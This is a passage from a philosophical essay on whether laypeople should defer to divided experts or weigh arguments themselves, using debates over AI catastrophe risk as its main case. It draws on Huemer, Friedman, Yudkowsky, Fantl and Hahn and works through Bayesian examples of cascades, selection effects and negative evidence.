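Neil Levy, whose rule about avoiding contrary material Boyd Millar rejected, defends deference more radically in *Bad Beliefs* (2021). He argues that people mostly form beliefs rationally, because they respond to other people's opinions, which are higher-order evidence. *Against Radical Epistemic Environmentalism* (Simpson and Handfield, 2025) explains his case that humans know so much because each generation copies the last, often without understanding why a practice works. A new student can easily tell the professors from the security staff, but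 cannot judge which of two professors is right. So Levy would have people defer to authorities because they are authorities, without trying to assess how good they are. He accepts that a climate change denier is rational in the same way when deferring to a podcaster who is an authority in the denier's community.

Simpson and Handfield agree with Levy that improving people's sources of information usually does more good than training them to reason, but they think Levy's account makes rationality too easy. They imagine a follower of a doomsday cult whose leader has announced when the world will end. The date passes, and the leader says the world will actually end in twelve months. The follower asks another credible person, who says it will not. Because the two authorities disagree, the follower cannot settle the matter just by deferring to authority. The follower may not understand the leader's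 astronomy, but can see that the leader invented an excuse after his prediction failed, and should stop believing him.

A layperson can watch AI experts on either side in the same way, and distrust those who never let a failed prediction count against their theory. Changing a forecast is not a fault in itself, and Carlsmith said openly that he had raised his.

Levy (2026), in *What should educators do about bad beliefs?*, defends a more guarded position. He writes that relying on other people's word is rational "so long as we remain sensitive to evidence of unreliability", and he thinks we ordinarily do. He also distinguishes settled science, such as evolution, from questions without a scientific consensus, such as what explains consciousness. The dispute over AI catastrophe looks much more like the dispute over consciousness.

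### When the experts disagree about AI

The experts Field surveyed fell into two camps, so under Huemer's rule a layperson should suspend judgement about whether AI will cause a catastrophe. Dismissing the risk would also break the rule, because the experts have not agreed that AI won't cause one. Someone who watches Cegłowski's talk and decides that the whole idea is nonsense breaks it as badly as someone who finishes Yudkowsky and Soares's book certain that everyone will die. A person who suspends judgement still has to decide how worried to be, but they should not base that decision on the talk or the book.

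The layperson could also apply the rule to each premise separately, deferring wherever the relevant experts agree. This would leave fewer open questions. But the argument depends on all six premises, so if experts are divided on even one, the conclusion stays open unless they agree that another is false.

Huemer allows people to assess a question themselves when there are no expert opinions to consult, as with a decision in their personal lives. On public questions, he thinks a layperson may do better than the experts only if something makes the experts less able than ordinary people to apply the methods of critical thinking, or if the experts have mostly not tried to apply them. The layperson needs good reason to believe that one of these conditions holds. Pointing out that experts can be biased is not enough, because ordinary people can be biased too.

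There are grounds for suspecting bias about AI. People who earn their living by building it have a reason to think it safe, and Carlsmith said that he and his colleagues were heavily selected for being worried. Huemer cites the philosopher Hilary Kornblith, who argues that intelligence can make bias worse by helping people rationalise what they want to believe. A layperson with no stake in the matter may therefore have an advantage in judging whether companies will act responsibly. But that layperson would still need technical knowledge to judge how training shapes a model's goals, and most laypeople have biases of their own. The first exception might therefore hold for some of the premises, but it is unlikely to hold for the whole argument.

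The second exception is more promising. A distinguished machine learning researcher may never have worked through the case for catastrophe, and their opinion of it may then be little better than a layperson's. Surveys can measure how many experts have worked through it. Even if many have not, a layperson can consult those who have, which is still easier than assessing the argument alone. However, Carlsmith, Soares and Thorstad have all studied the argument closely and still differ widely about how strong it is.

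## The case for working through the arguments yourself

The economist David Friedman read Huemer's case for deference and reached the opposite conclusion. He accepts that few people can evaluate the original data as an expert would. He recommends finding intelligent people who argue for each side, judging their arguments as well as you can, and dropping anyone who turns out to be dishonest or incompetent. This is easier because the partisans will already have done much of the research.

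One of Friedman's reasons is that expertise rarely covers a whole controversy. He accepts that climatologists predict temperatures better than he can. But the harm from warming depends partly on economics and on how crops respond to carbon dioxide, and climatologists usually aren't experts on either. Given their temperature forecasts, he sees little reason to prefer their conclusions about policy to his own.

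He also thinks that expert opinion gets distorted on its way to the public. The summary of a report by the UN's climate panel warned that a larger proportion of tropical cyclones would be severe. According to Friedman, the body of the report attributed this to a fall in the number of weak cyclones, with no rise in the number of severe ones. For example, if 20 of 100 storms are severe and 20 of the weak ones disappear, the severe share rises from 20% to 25%, though the number of severe storms stays the same. A reader can notice this without training in climatology. Friedman concludes that the summary is slanted, and that readers should trust the body of the report more and news stories less, since reporters rarely read past the summary.

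Checks like this are good for catching bad arguers, but they seldom settle the question. Finding a misleading sentence about cyclones doesn't help a reader estimate how much the planet will warm. Likewise, someone reading about AI can look up a survey and find that it didn't include the question reported in the headline. That is a good reason to stop trusting the journalist, but it doesn't help the reader estimate the probability of Carlsmith's third premise. The reader also has to check both sides equally hard, or they will find mistakes only on the side they dislike.

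Friedman's last argument is that deference corrupts the experts. If most people believe whatever the experts believe, partisans have an incentive to control who counts as an expert. He quotes a leaked email in which the climatologist Michael Mann suggested that colleagues stop submitting papers to a journal that had published criticism of his work. The email could have been an attempt to silence critics, but a scientist who thought the journal had low standards might have written the same thing. An outsider would have to judge the criticism to tell which it was, and that takes expertise.

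Huemer replied in the comments that he and Friedman hardly disagreed, because Friedman was writing for unusually smart people. He thought Friedman should keep thinking for himself, but said there are very few David Friedmans and most other people would "mess it up". He also noticed that one of Friedman's examples relied on deference. When Friedman criticised the economist Paul Krugman for changing his mind about the minimum wage, he pointed out that most economists disagreed with Krugman's new view and suggested a reason for bias, but didn't discuss the economics.

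If Huemer is right, readers have to decide whether they are among the few who should think for themselves, and many who would do it badly will decide that they are.

### Modesty taken to its limit

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued against this kind of worry in his book *Inadequate Equilibria*, eight years before *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He calls it modest epistemology, which *Book review* (2017) loosely summarises as reluctance to believe that one knows better than the average person.

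Modesty has some mathematical support. In 1976 Robert Aumann proved that two ideal reasoners with the same priors cannot keep disagreeing once each knows the other's opinion, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on. So if two people with the same priors hear each other out and still disagree, at least one has made a mistake. A modest person sees no reason to assume it was the other one, since crackpots also believe that the mistake is someone else's.

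Yudkowsky replies by stating the rule in general form. Under this rule, you group yourself with everyone who would describe themselves as you do, and assume that you are as reliable as the group's average member. He applies it to the belief that you are awake. Most dreamers also think they are awake, and people sleep for about a third of their lives, so he calculates that you should think there is a 33% chance you are asleep. That figure is a little high, because people don't dream all night. But even if people dream for only two hours a day and are awake for sixteen, the rule gives 11%, which is still absurd. You can tell that you are awake from the details of your experience, even though a dreamer might claim to do the same.

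Yudkowsky's other example is religion. A defender of modesty told him that people should think of their brains as receivers handed out at random, with no reason to expect their own to be better than average. Yudkowsky asked why the man didn't believe in God, when most people do. "No," the man said. "Just no." Yudkowsky then asked why, if the man could say that to most of humanity, Yudkowsky couldn't say it to physicists about quantum mechanics. Counting only scientists' opinions doesn't help, because a believer can just as well count only priests' opinions. Everyone has to use their own judgement to choose whom to defer to.

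Yudkowsky does defer when he has specific evidence that he should. He once spent about two months writing a script for teaching people to ignore sunk costs (money or effort they cannot recover), although his colleague Anna Salamon had advised him to find some volunteers and improvise. The script failed badly, and he became much more hesitant to disagree with her. Judging by reputation would have misled him, since he was better known than she was. But a modest person might have asked an experienced teacher instead of following either of them.

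Yudkowsky's argument works against a rule that nobody could follow consistently, but Alexander and Huemer don't propose that rule. Alexander distrusts himself on ancient history because he tested himself on it and failed, which is the sort of specific evidence Yudkowsky wants people to use. Huemer would have people defer to those who have studied a subject rather than to the average person. Yudkowsky shows that everyone must trust their own judgement about something, if only about whom to believe, but a layperson could accept this and still distrust their judgement about AI.

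Yudkowsky says he would take modesty seriously if he saw modest people outperform him. One reader replied by citing the psychologist Philip Tetlock's forecasting research, in which a careful combination of many people's forecasts beat almost every individual. Another pointed out that the same research had found "superforecasters", who beat the average participant year after year. These people can know they are better than average because somebody scored their forecasts, but most laypeople have no such scores. *Book review* makes a similar demand of anyone who claims to see what respected institutions have missed, and Yudkowsky warns in *Living in an Inadequate World*, another chapter of his book, that sloppy thinkers will find broken experts wherever they look. *Disciplined iconoclasm* sets a harder test, which is that a dissenter has to correct more errors than expert communities would have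 corrected on their own, without adding even more errors.

### The AI messiah

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members think preventing an AI catastrophe is a priority. In *The AI messiah*, a post on the movement's online forum, Briggs (2022) asked them to imagine a man who says that God is coming to Earth, perhaps in 100 or 200 years but perhaps in 20. The man says that people will have heaven on Earth if they prepare, and that they will all die or worse if they don't. Briggs claimed that most arguments for spending heavily on AI safety have the same form. He gave such arguments almost no weight, because humanity has heard many claims like this and all have been wrong so far. Surveys of experts within the community wouldn't change his mind much, since believers in earlier prophecies could have pointed to their own experts.

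Cegłowski had judged his robed visitors largely by how they looked and behaved. Briggs was asking how often claims like theirs come true, which depends on which claims count as similar. One commenter suggested comparing them to a physicist warning of atomic weapons in 1942, a doctor who wants to lock down a province in January 2020, and an Aztec scout reporting strangers in giant boats in 1519. Briggs replied that he meant only claims about a godlike being who brings either paradise or death. The commenter doubted that there were many independent claims of that kind, since Christianity had probably inspired many of them.

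Both sides chose examples that suited them. The commenter's three examples were all warnings that proved correct, and nobody counted the false alarms about weapons, diseases and invaders. Briggs's category contains only failures, but it may leave out the cases that most resemble AI. To choose between the categories, a person has to ask what AI is like, which already involves some direct assessment.

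Thomas Kwa, who was planning a career in AI safety, replied that most people who meet a complicated argument like this one have epistemic learned helplessness, and that this is often good. But he said that, taken to an extreme, it becomes the modesty that Yudkowsky attacked, which would mean giving Christianity a 31.1% chance of being the correct religion and Islam 24.9%. To reject modesty and still believe true things, you need a way of thinking that reaches the truth more often than average. Kwa believed that the people working on AI risk had one. He expected that if he thought about something for long enough, discussed it with colleagues, posted it on the forum and invited criticism, he would end up either right or aware that the question was too hard.

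Briggs told him the point about epistemic learned helplessness was basically correct. He thought they differed mainly in how far to trust the inside view over the outside view. He later added that people should not become complacent about AI just because its prophets sound messianic.

Even if Kwa is right that his community does better than average, its conclusion may still be improbable. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 dramatic warnings are true, and that a careful group accepts 90% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones. It will accept 9 true warnings and 99 false ones. A warning it accepts is about eight times as likely to be true as a random one, but still has an 11 in 12 chance of being false. The group's conclusion would be probable only if the group were much more selective than this, or if warnings like the one about AI were true more often.

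Kwa's evidence is a description of how the community works, and a confident sect might describe itself similarly. Better evidence would be a record of which strange ideas the community accepted or rejected before anyone knew the answer and how each turned out, with the same record for comparable outsiders. Ideas that members found exciting at first and later dropped would be especially informative, because they would show that the criticism Kwa describes changes minds. Scores from forecasting tournaments would help a little, though someone who predicts next year's elections well may not be good at predicting what a new kind of machine will do.

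The judgements would also have to be independent. Another commenter had asked many effective altruists who worked on or were interested in AI risk why they thought it was so important, and one of the first answers was usually some version of "a lot of smart people are very worried about it". People who reason this way add to the number of believers without having checked the argument.

Other writers are less confident than Kwa about the community's methods. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem outside academia, leaving behind academia's problems and perhaps some of its strengths. *Against EA community received wisdom* claims that effective altruism has a "rot", and attributes it to wrong answers to questions such as whether the forum is a good tool for finding the truth and how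 much peer review helps. Kwa himself was very worried that the community's thinking would deteriorate, and put the chance at probably more than 10%.

A layperson with a book also doesn't have Kwa's colleagues, critics or years to work on the arguments. If somebody did show that his community was reliable, the layperson would have a reason to use its beliefs as a proxy, but that wouldn't be a reason to assess the argument alone.

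### What is different about AI

Assessing the arguments directly may still make more sense for AI catastrophe than for most scientific questions, because the experts are divided and get very little feedback on their predictions. A weather forecaster who predicts rain finds out the next day whether it rained, and gradually improves. Nobody who has predicted that AI will or won't disempower humanity has had a chance to learn from the result. This should lower laypeople's confidence in the experts without raising their confidence in themselves, because laypeople have had no feedback either.

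Several of the premises are also not technical, and on moral questions such as premise 6, it is unclear whether anyone is an expert. Vaidya cites an experiment by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman in which the order of a series of moral scenarios substantially affected philosophers' judgements, even those of philosophers with PhDs in ethics. Vaidya also points out that you can test a financial adviser by seeing whether you make money, but there is no comparable test for a moral adviser.

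A layperson may therefore be as entitled to a view on premise 6 as anyone, but that view usually makes little difference to the overall probability. Lowering Carlsmith's 95% to 70% only reduces his total from 5.1% to 3.8%. Premises 4 and 5 matter more, and laypeople may also have something to contribute there.

Finally, the public has to vote on what to do about AI. Vaidya argues that democracies seek the free assent of their citizens, which means that people accept a conclusion because they understand the argument for it. He distinguishes this from mere agreement, which can result from pressure or misunderstanding. His argument is a good reason to explain AI policy to voters, but it concerns the legitimacy of a decision, and a whole country could assent to something false. Voters also have to decide how much risk they would accept in exchange for the benefits of AI. Experts can't make that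 decision for them, but voters can make it using someone else's estimate of the risk.

### What understanding adds

A layperson who defers can end up with a true belief but may not understand why it is true. Matheson (2022), in *Why Think for Yourself?*, gives the example of Dana, a logic student whose professor tells her that a certain rule never leads from truth to falsehood. She believes him, and may even know that he is right. Later she works through the rule herself and sees why it holds. Her belief hasn't changed, but she now has an understanding that she couldn't have gotten just by trusting her professor.

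Understanding can also make later beliefs more accurate. Bill, another of Matheson's characters, believes that butter is healthier than margarine because a reliable source said so. If he then hears that certain studies were seriously flawed, he can't tell that this matters unless he knows his source relied on them. Similarly, someone who has only heard that Carlsmith put the risk at 5% wouldn't know whether to change that number if researchers found a dependable way to control what goals an AI system learns. A reader who knew Carlsmith's six premises would see that premise 3 had become less likely.

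Trying and failing has some value too. Matheson imagines a student who spends a summer on the problem of personal identity, which philosophers have not resolved, and fails to resolve it herself. She still learns the main positions and the objections to them, and perhaps some humility about her own abilities.

But Matheson doesn't think any of this justifies believing your own conclusion over the experts'. He agrees with Huemer on that, and objects only to deferring *without* also thinking. He warns that novices who work through the evidence may bungle it and move away from the truth, so the benefits depend on their remembering not to trust the result too much.

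### If everybody copied

There is also a collective argument for direct assessment. Vaidya says that if everyone followed Huemer's advice, there would eventually be no experts on settled questions, because nobody would have practised thinking about them. The majority view would survive only because people had held it in the past. Huemer could answer that his advice is for people who aren't going to become experts. But widespread copying of other people's views can cause problems even when many people are capable of judging the arguments.

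Suppose a hundred people decide in turn whether an argument is sound, and at the outset it is equally likely to be sound or unsound. Each person studies it privately, forms an impression that is right 70% of the time, and then announces a verdict to everyone who comes later. The argument is unsound, but the first two people get the wrong impression and announce that it is sound. The third person's impression is that it is unsound, but two verdicts outweigh one impression, so she also announces that it is sound. The fourth person ignores her verdict because he realises she would have given it whatever her impression was. The first two verdicts still outweigh his own impression, so he copies them, and so does everyone after him. The hundredth person hears ninety-nine people agree that the argument is sound because the first two were mistaken. Economists call this an information cascade.

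The first two people are both wrong 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3) and both right 49% of the time. Otherwise they disagree, assuming the second person trusts their own impression over the first verdict. Their verdicts then cancel out, and the next two people start afresh. So about 16% of cascades (9 out of 58) are wrong, and a longer line doesn't reduce that share. If all hundred people had announced their own impressions instead, the majority would almost certainly have been right.

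Yet copying was a reasonable choice for each person who did it. Someone late in the line is right about 84% of the time if they copy, compared with 70% if they follow their own impression. But copying also deprives everyone else of information. The cascade is therefore a good argument that somebody should assess the evidence independently, but it gives little reason to think any particular layperson would be better off doing so.

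Not everybody needs to work through the arguments. If 25 people announced their own impressions, the majority of them would be right about 98% of the time, and a million others could copy that majority. The 25 don't have to be laypeople either. A commenter on Friedman's post brought up Ignaz Semmelweis, who prevented most cases of childbed fever by washing his hands before delivering babies, and whose colleagues drove him out of the profession. Semmelweis refused to copy his colleagues, but he was a doctor, not a layperson. Matheson doubts that one more novice looking into a question improves society's position much. Vaidya is more hopeful, because a novice sometimes thinks of a counterexample that the experts missed. For AI, the novice most likely to do this is someone with relevant knowledge of their own, such as a diplomat.

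The 98% figure depends on the 25 people making their mistakes independently. If they have all read the same book, or joined a community because they were already worried about AI, they may all make the same mistake, and the group could be little more reliable than one person.

People can also defer without hiding their evidence. A comment on *In defence of epistemic modesty* distinguishes a person's own impression from the belief they hold after taking other people's views into account. The third person in the line could have said that the argument looked unsound to her but that she was going along with the first two. She would have been just as likely to be right, and the fourth person could have used her impression too.

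## Whether an argument you cannot rebut is evidence for its conclusion

Each person in the line of a hundred had a private impression worth sharing, because it was right 70% of the time. Alexander gives his own impressions of ancient history no weight. *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* argues that convincingness "provides no evidence either way" if false arguments sound as good as true ones. This is correct, but it applies only when the two are *equally* convincing. When they are not, you can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for changing a belief in response to evidence, to work out how much a convincing argument should change your belief.

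The rule is simplest with odds. A probability of 5% is the same as odds of 1 to 19, because the claim is false in 19 cases for every one in which it is true. You multiply the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

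The rule is suitable for judging which policy gives a layperson the most accurate beliefs. The psychologist Ulrike Hahn (2020), in *Argument Quality in Real World Argumentation*, cites formal results showing that people who want to minimize the squared gap between their probabilities and the truth should update their beliefs by this rule.

Take a claim to which a layperson gives a 5% chance. (The figure is only an example, and where a real prior should come from is a harder question.) Suppose that arguments for true claims convince this person 90% of the time. What they should believe after an argument convinces them depends on how often arguments for false claims do the same:

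| Chance of being convinced if the claim is false | Likelihood ratio | New probability |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 5% |
| 60% | 1.5 | 7.3% |
| 30% | 3 | 13.6% |

The middle row is easier to understand as a count. Of 1,000 such claims, 50 are true and 950 are false. A layperson who hears an argument for each ends up believing 45 of the true claims and 570 of the false ones, so only 7.3% of the claims they believe (45 of 615) are true.

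So Alexander is right only if the ratio is exactly one. To know that, he would need to know how often true theories convince him as well as how often false ones do, and his experience with Velikovsky showed only that false ones often did. Suppose he thinks false arguments convince him either 90% or 30% of the time, and considers the two rates equally likely. The average is 60%, which puts him in the middle row. Someone who merely suspects that they can't tell true arguments from false ones should therefore still change their mind a little.

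The ratio can also be below one, because an author of false history can choose the most satisfying story, while an archaeologist has to work with whatever is dug up. If false arguments in some field convince you 90% of the time and true ones only 60%, being convinced should lower your belief from 5% to 3.4%. Someone who finds this as plausible as the reverse is back to a ratio of one, so Alexander's advice is right for them on average.

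But he goes further than his reasoning allows when he says he would refuse to admit "even the slightest possibility" that the other person is right. A likelihood ratio of one leaves a 5% belief at 5% rather than reducing it to zero. The difference hardly matters for claims about the Early Bronze Age, but it matters a great deal for human extinction.

Being good at judging arguments also helps less than one might expect, because people make bad arguments for true claims as well as false ones. Suppose sound arguments convince you 90% of the time and unsound ones 30%, but only half of the arguments you hear for true claims are sound. Arguments for true claims then convince you 60% of the time, which is twice as often as arguments for false claims, so a convincing argument raises a 5% belief to 9.5%. If all the arguments for true claims were sound, they would convince you three times as often,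 and the belief would rise to 13.6%.

### The best of twenty attempts

These figures assume that you hear one argument and would have heard it whatever its quality. But published arguments usually reach people after a lot of selection. An author tries several versions on friends, an editor turns down dull manuscripts, and readers share the articles that convinced them.

Suppose a single attempt at an argument would convince you 30% of the time if the claim is true and 10% of the time if it is false, a ratio of 3. Now suppose people make twenty independent attempts and you hear only the best. The probability that all twenty fail is 0.7²⁰, or 0.08%, if the claim is true and 0.9²⁰, or 12.2%, if it is false. A convincing argument therefore reaches you 99.9% of the time if the claim is true and 87.8% of the time if it is false, so the ratio falls to about 1.14.

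| Attempts | Convinced if true | Convinced if false | Likelihood ratio | A 5% belief becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 10% | 3 | 13.6% |
| 5 | 83% | 41% | 2.03 | 9.7% |
| 10 | 97% | 65% | 1.49 | 7.3% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 87.8% | 1.14 | 5.6% |

Your judgement is equally good in every row. Being convinced means less in the last one because it was almost bound to happen.

Selection makes a failure to convince you stronger evidence against the claim. If the best of twenty independent attempts leaves you unconvinced, the probability that the claim is true drops from 5% to about 1 in 2,900. Real attempts are rarely independent, though, and twenty rewrites of the same idea may count for little more than one or two attempts. Selection then matters much less, whether or not the argument convinces you.

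A layperson who reads one successful book about AI, or watches a popular talk like Cegłowski's, is probably in the lower half of the table. If the best argument for a claim and the best argument against it both convince you, and both were selected in the same way, the two ratios cancel and your confidence in the claim should return to what it was before you heard either argument.

### The hired arguer

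Yudkowsky (2007), who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* eighteen years later, describes an extreme case of selection in *The Bottom Line*. He imagines two sealed boxes, A and B, one of which contains a diamond. Unreliable signs, such as a blue stamp, suggest which box it is in. A clever arguer offers to argue for whichever owner pays more, and the owner of box B outbids the other. The arguer first writes the conclusion, that box B contains the diamond, at the bottom of a page, then fills the space above with signs that favour B and leaves out all the signs that favour A.

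Yudkowsky says the arguer's conclusion is evidence only of which box's owner paid more, because the arguer chose it before considering any signs. He contrasts this with a curious inquirer who first lists all the signs and then writes that box B has an 85% chance of containing the diamond. The inquirer would have written a different number if the signs had been different.

This is right about the bottom line, but the signs above it can still be informative. Suppose there are ten signs, each of which favours the correct box 60% of the time, and the arguer lists every one that favours B. A listener who hears seven signs and considers only those will give B a 94% chance. A listener who knows there were ten can infer that the other three favour A, which lowers the chance to 84%. If the arguer can list only four, the other six favour A, and the chance that B holds the diamond is 31%.

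One reply to Yudkowsky is that a clever arguer's case is weak evidence rather than none. A convincing case needs supporting facts, and many false claims don't have enough of them. A prosecutor who produces ten eyewitnesses and a security video has given the jury good evidence, even though it is her job to argue for guilt. If her best evidence is a fight the defendant got into at school, the jury should probably be less suspicious than before. The case is no evidence at all if the arguer knows nothing the listener doesn't and could have argued equally well for either side.

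Yudkowsky mostly agrees. He meant *The Bottom Line* as a warning about one's own thinking, as when someone decides not to pay to repair a car's squealing brakes and then looks for reasons not to repair them. He warns against using the essay to dismiss conclusions one dislikes, and adds that if the world's cleverest arguer points out that the sun is shining, it is probably daytime. A comment on the essay draws the same distinction, but adds that when reading someone else's article, it is important to know whether the arguments are a biased sample.

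Starting with a conclusion may not be a fault. In the discussion of *Against the Bottom Line*, one person reports always having the conclusion first, by intuition, and then looking for reasoning to support it. On this account, the bias mostly comes in afterwards, when people stop checking their reasoning too early. If so, a layperson should care less about whether an author was already convinced than about whether the author has ever dropped an argument that turned out to be bad. Carlsmith's doubt about his own multiplication is a good sign of this kind.

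A layperson reading an argument about AI does not know how many considerations the author had to choose from. The seven presented might be seven out of ten or seven out of thirty. Reading the critics helps even someone who cannot tell which side argues better, because critics have every reason to list the considerations the author left out.

### Are amateurs better protected?

Fantl uses the same mathematics to defend his claim that amateurs are in some ways better protected than experts. In his coin example, one head is very weak evidence that a coin favours heads, because a fair coin often lands that way. A thousand heads in a row would be strong evidence, because they would be very surprising from a fair coin. Likewise, an argument that seems flawless to you is strong evidence for its conclusion only if you would be surprised to find no flaw in a misleading argument.

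Suppose an expert and an amateur both give a claim a 5% chance of being true, and neither can find a flaw in an argument for it. Arguments for true claims seem flawless to both of them 90% of the time. Arguments for false claims seem flawless to the expert 10% of the time and to the amateur 85% of the time. The expert should now give the claim a 32% chance, while the amateur should raise it only to 5.3%.

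Fantl thinks an amateur would often miss a flaw because it lies outside the argument. Judging a statistical argument requires knowing what other statistical methods someone could have used against it, as well as following the statistics in it. A historical argument may contain only true facts but leave out the ones that matter. An amateur is more likely to lack some of the necessary background when an argument uses many kinds of evidence and method, as Carlsmith's premises do.

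Fantl uses an example from the philosopher David Christensen to answer the objection that you have the argument itself as evidence, and not just the fact that it convinced you. Someone solves a logic puzzle and then learns that they have taken a drug that makes 80% of people get nearly all such puzzles wrong. They happen to be immune, and their reasoning is perfect, but they should still become much less confident in their answer. Rechecking the steps won't help, because they have reason to doubt their ability to check them.

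Fantl also considers a case where an amateur should change their mind. A surgeon tells you that you have a broken wrist. Later, in another doctor's office, you notice your X-ray with a note saying no fracture is visible, and you can't see one either. You know nothing about X-rays, but you should no longer be sure that your wrist is broken. According to Fantl, this is because such an X-ray would be surprising if the wrist were broken, whereas on any controversial question you should expect to find arguments against your view. The X-ray would hardly matter if the second doctor worked for your employer and was certain to produce something of the kind, which is another example of the effect of selection.

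But being an amateur weakens the arguments on both sides. In the example above, the amateur's likelihood ratio was about 1.06. If they started undecided and became sceptical by reading equally hard arguments against the claim, the first argument should have moved them from 50% to 51% confident that the claim is false. It would take about fifty independent arguments to make them 95% confident. They cannot have got their confidence that way, so if it is justified, it must come from somewhere else.

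Fantl's solution is that people can rely on evidence they are good at judging, and his best example is what experts say. Most people can't assess climate data, but they have been judging what other people tell them all their lives. Someone who believes in global warming because scientists agree about it can reasonably ignore a clever paper by a dissenter. This works, but as Fantl's critics argue, the protection then comes from the experts and not from being an amateur. If you know there is a lot of evidence you can't understand, and have no idea what the experts make of it, you should probably suspend judgement, because the small part you do understand may be unrepresentative.

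Experts disagree about AI catastrophe, so deferring to them cannot protect laypeople from persuasive but false arguments. A layperson who gives catastrophe a 5% chance may have a good reason not to let a book raise that estimate, but the same reason applies to whatever talk or article led them to 5%.

Further study would not, on average, change an amateur's belief, so it is less of a problem than it seems that they may keep it only because they didn't study enough to lose it, though some people find this uncomfortable. Suppose the amateur's belief starts at 5%. If they became an expert, there is about a 14% chance that they would still find the argument flawless and their belief would rise to 32%, and an 86% chance that they would find a flaw and it would fall to 0.6%. Weighted by those chances, the average is still 5%. They would learn something by studying, but they can't know in advance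 which way it would move them.

Fantl also wondered whether you can dismiss an argument because earlier arguments for similar conclusions turned out to be wrong, much as Briggs dismissed AI prophecies. He hopes some limited version of this reasoning is right, but worries it would also justify dismissing current scientific theories, since many past theories also seemed flawless and were later refuted.

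### When specialists have found no flaw

If one reader can't rebut an argument, that is a fact about the reader. It is much better evidence for the conclusion if specialists who wanted to rebut the argument have tried and failed. Both inferences are arguments from ignorance, which textbooks usually list as a fallacy. *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?* (Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir, 2005) compares the argument that ghosts exist because nobody has proven they don't with the argument that a drug is safe because nobody has found any side effects. The first is silly, but medicine relies on arguments like the second, so the form can't be what is wrong.

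They explain that the value of finding nothing depends on how likely you were to find something if it was there. Suppose a drug has an even chance of being toxic, and a trial detects toxicity 80% of the time if it is there and gives a false alarm 5% of the time if it isn't. If the trial finds nothing, the drug has an 83% chance of being safe. A positive result would be stronger evidence, giving the drug a 94% chance of being toxic. If nobody has run a trial, the lack of evidence of toxicity doesn't make the drug any more likely to be safe. The ghost argument fails because our methods of detecting ghosts, or their absence, are so poor, and because ghosts were improbable to begin with.

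Looking for flaws in an argument is a similar test. Suppose you are 90% sure that an argument contains a serious flaw, and that you would notice such a flaw 10% of the time. If you look and find nothing, you should still be 89% sure that it is there. If specialists would find it 80% of the time, and they find nothing, you should be only 64% sure. (This assumes that nobody finds flaws that don't exist.)

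The absence of a rebuttal from specialists supports an argument only if they have looked for flaws, were willing to publish what they found, and you would have heard about it. Hahn and colleagues give the example of a train timetable. If it doesn't list Hatfield, you can conclude that the train doesn't stop there, because timetables list every stop. But if the organiser of a staff picnic tells you that Smith hasn't said he isn't coming, you can conclude that he is coming if everyone has replied, whereas you learn nothing if nobody has.

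In one of their experiments, 73 students and staff at Cardiff University read short dialogues on subjects such as privatising public transport and rated from 0 to 10 how convinced a character should be. Arguments from reliable sources averaged 5.6, against 3.2 for unreliable ones such as passers-by interviewed on television. Positive arguments averaged 4.5 and negative ones 4.3. In another experiment, with 72 undergraduates, negative evidence was more convincing on some subjects than on others. Participants found it fairly convincing that a book was on the shelf if the library catalogue did not say it was missing, with an average rating of 6.2. So people have roughly the right intuitions about when a lack of evidence is informative. But the ratings show only that their judgements moved in the right direction, not by the right amount, and participants did not have to work out for themselves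 whether a source was reliable.

A layperson should give less weight to the lack of a widely accepted refutation of the AI catastrophe argument than its supporters might hope. Several specialists, including Thorstad, think they have found serious gaps in the argument, but nobody has produced a refutation that nearly all the other specialists accept. There might well be no such refutation even if the argument were wrong, because several of Carlsmith's premises are forecasts. If mathematicians find no mistake in a claimed proof of a famous theorem for ten years, the proof is probably good, but nobody can check in the same way whether governments will fail to contain a dangerous AI system decades from now.

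The same test applies to the reassuring observation that no AI has disempowered humanity so far. If only much more capable systems could do so, this observation is weak evidence that those systems would be safe, just as a drug trial at a tenth of the dose is weak evidence that the full dose is safe.

Even if the other side has the burden of proof, you still have to work out how likely the missing evidence was to turn up. Philosophers often explain the ghost argument as an unfair attempt to shift that burden, but Hahn and colleagues reply that this only labels the argument as weak.

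### Bad arguments from good advocates

If hearing a good argument for a claim should raise your belief in it, then expecting a good argument and not hearing one should lower your belief. This follows from Bayes' rule, because your current belief is an average of the beliefs you might hold after listening. If some of those are higher than your current belief, others must be lower.

The economist Bryan Caplan applies this to everyday disagreement in *The Bayesian Prisoners' Dilemma*. He says that when someone sends you an article for a claim, you should ask whether it is stronger or weaker than you expected. One of the smartest people he knows regularly sent him links supporting "social justice", and Caplan came to think even less of the movement, because he reasoned that a better case would have reached him if one existed.

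The effect depends on how skilled the advocate is. Suppose a brilliant advocate would give you a good argument 90% of the time if the claim were true and 50% of the time if it were false. If the argument you get is bad, your belief in the claim should fall from 5% to about 1%. With a poor advocate, who would give a good argument 20% of the time if the claim were true and 15% if it were false, a bad argument should lower your belief only from 5% to 4.7%. A brilliant person's belief in the claim is also evidence for it. If that had first raised your belief from 5% to 10%, the bad argument would then lower it to about 2%.

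Caplan's example is less convincing than his principle, because people who share links don't necessarily send the best case they can make, and he was judging arguments for a movement he already disliked. Fantl warns that people who want to protect their beliefs find flaws in sound arguments as well as unsound ones. If you would have called the article weak whether or not it was, its apparent weakness is no evidence. Apparent weakness is also no evidence for a layperson who can't tell good arguments about AI from bad ones.

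An argument with a real flaw may still support its conclusion. In *Bayesian Argumentation and the Value of Logical Validity*, Eva and Hartmann (2018) note that logically invalid arguments can considerably raise the probability of their conclusions. "If it rained, the street is wet; the street is wet; so it rained" is invalid, since someone may have washed the street, but a wet street is still good evidence of rain.

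Readers can also easily mistake a popular argument for the best one available. A newcomer who reads only the popular objections that Swoboda and colleagues examined might decide that the danger must be real because the critics have nothing better, without ever hearing of Thorstad's objections. People can exploit this mistake too. A commenter on Econlib, where Caplan's post first appeared, quoted Alexander Pope's line about damning "with faint praise". An opponent of a view could do it more harm by defending it feebly than by attacking it.

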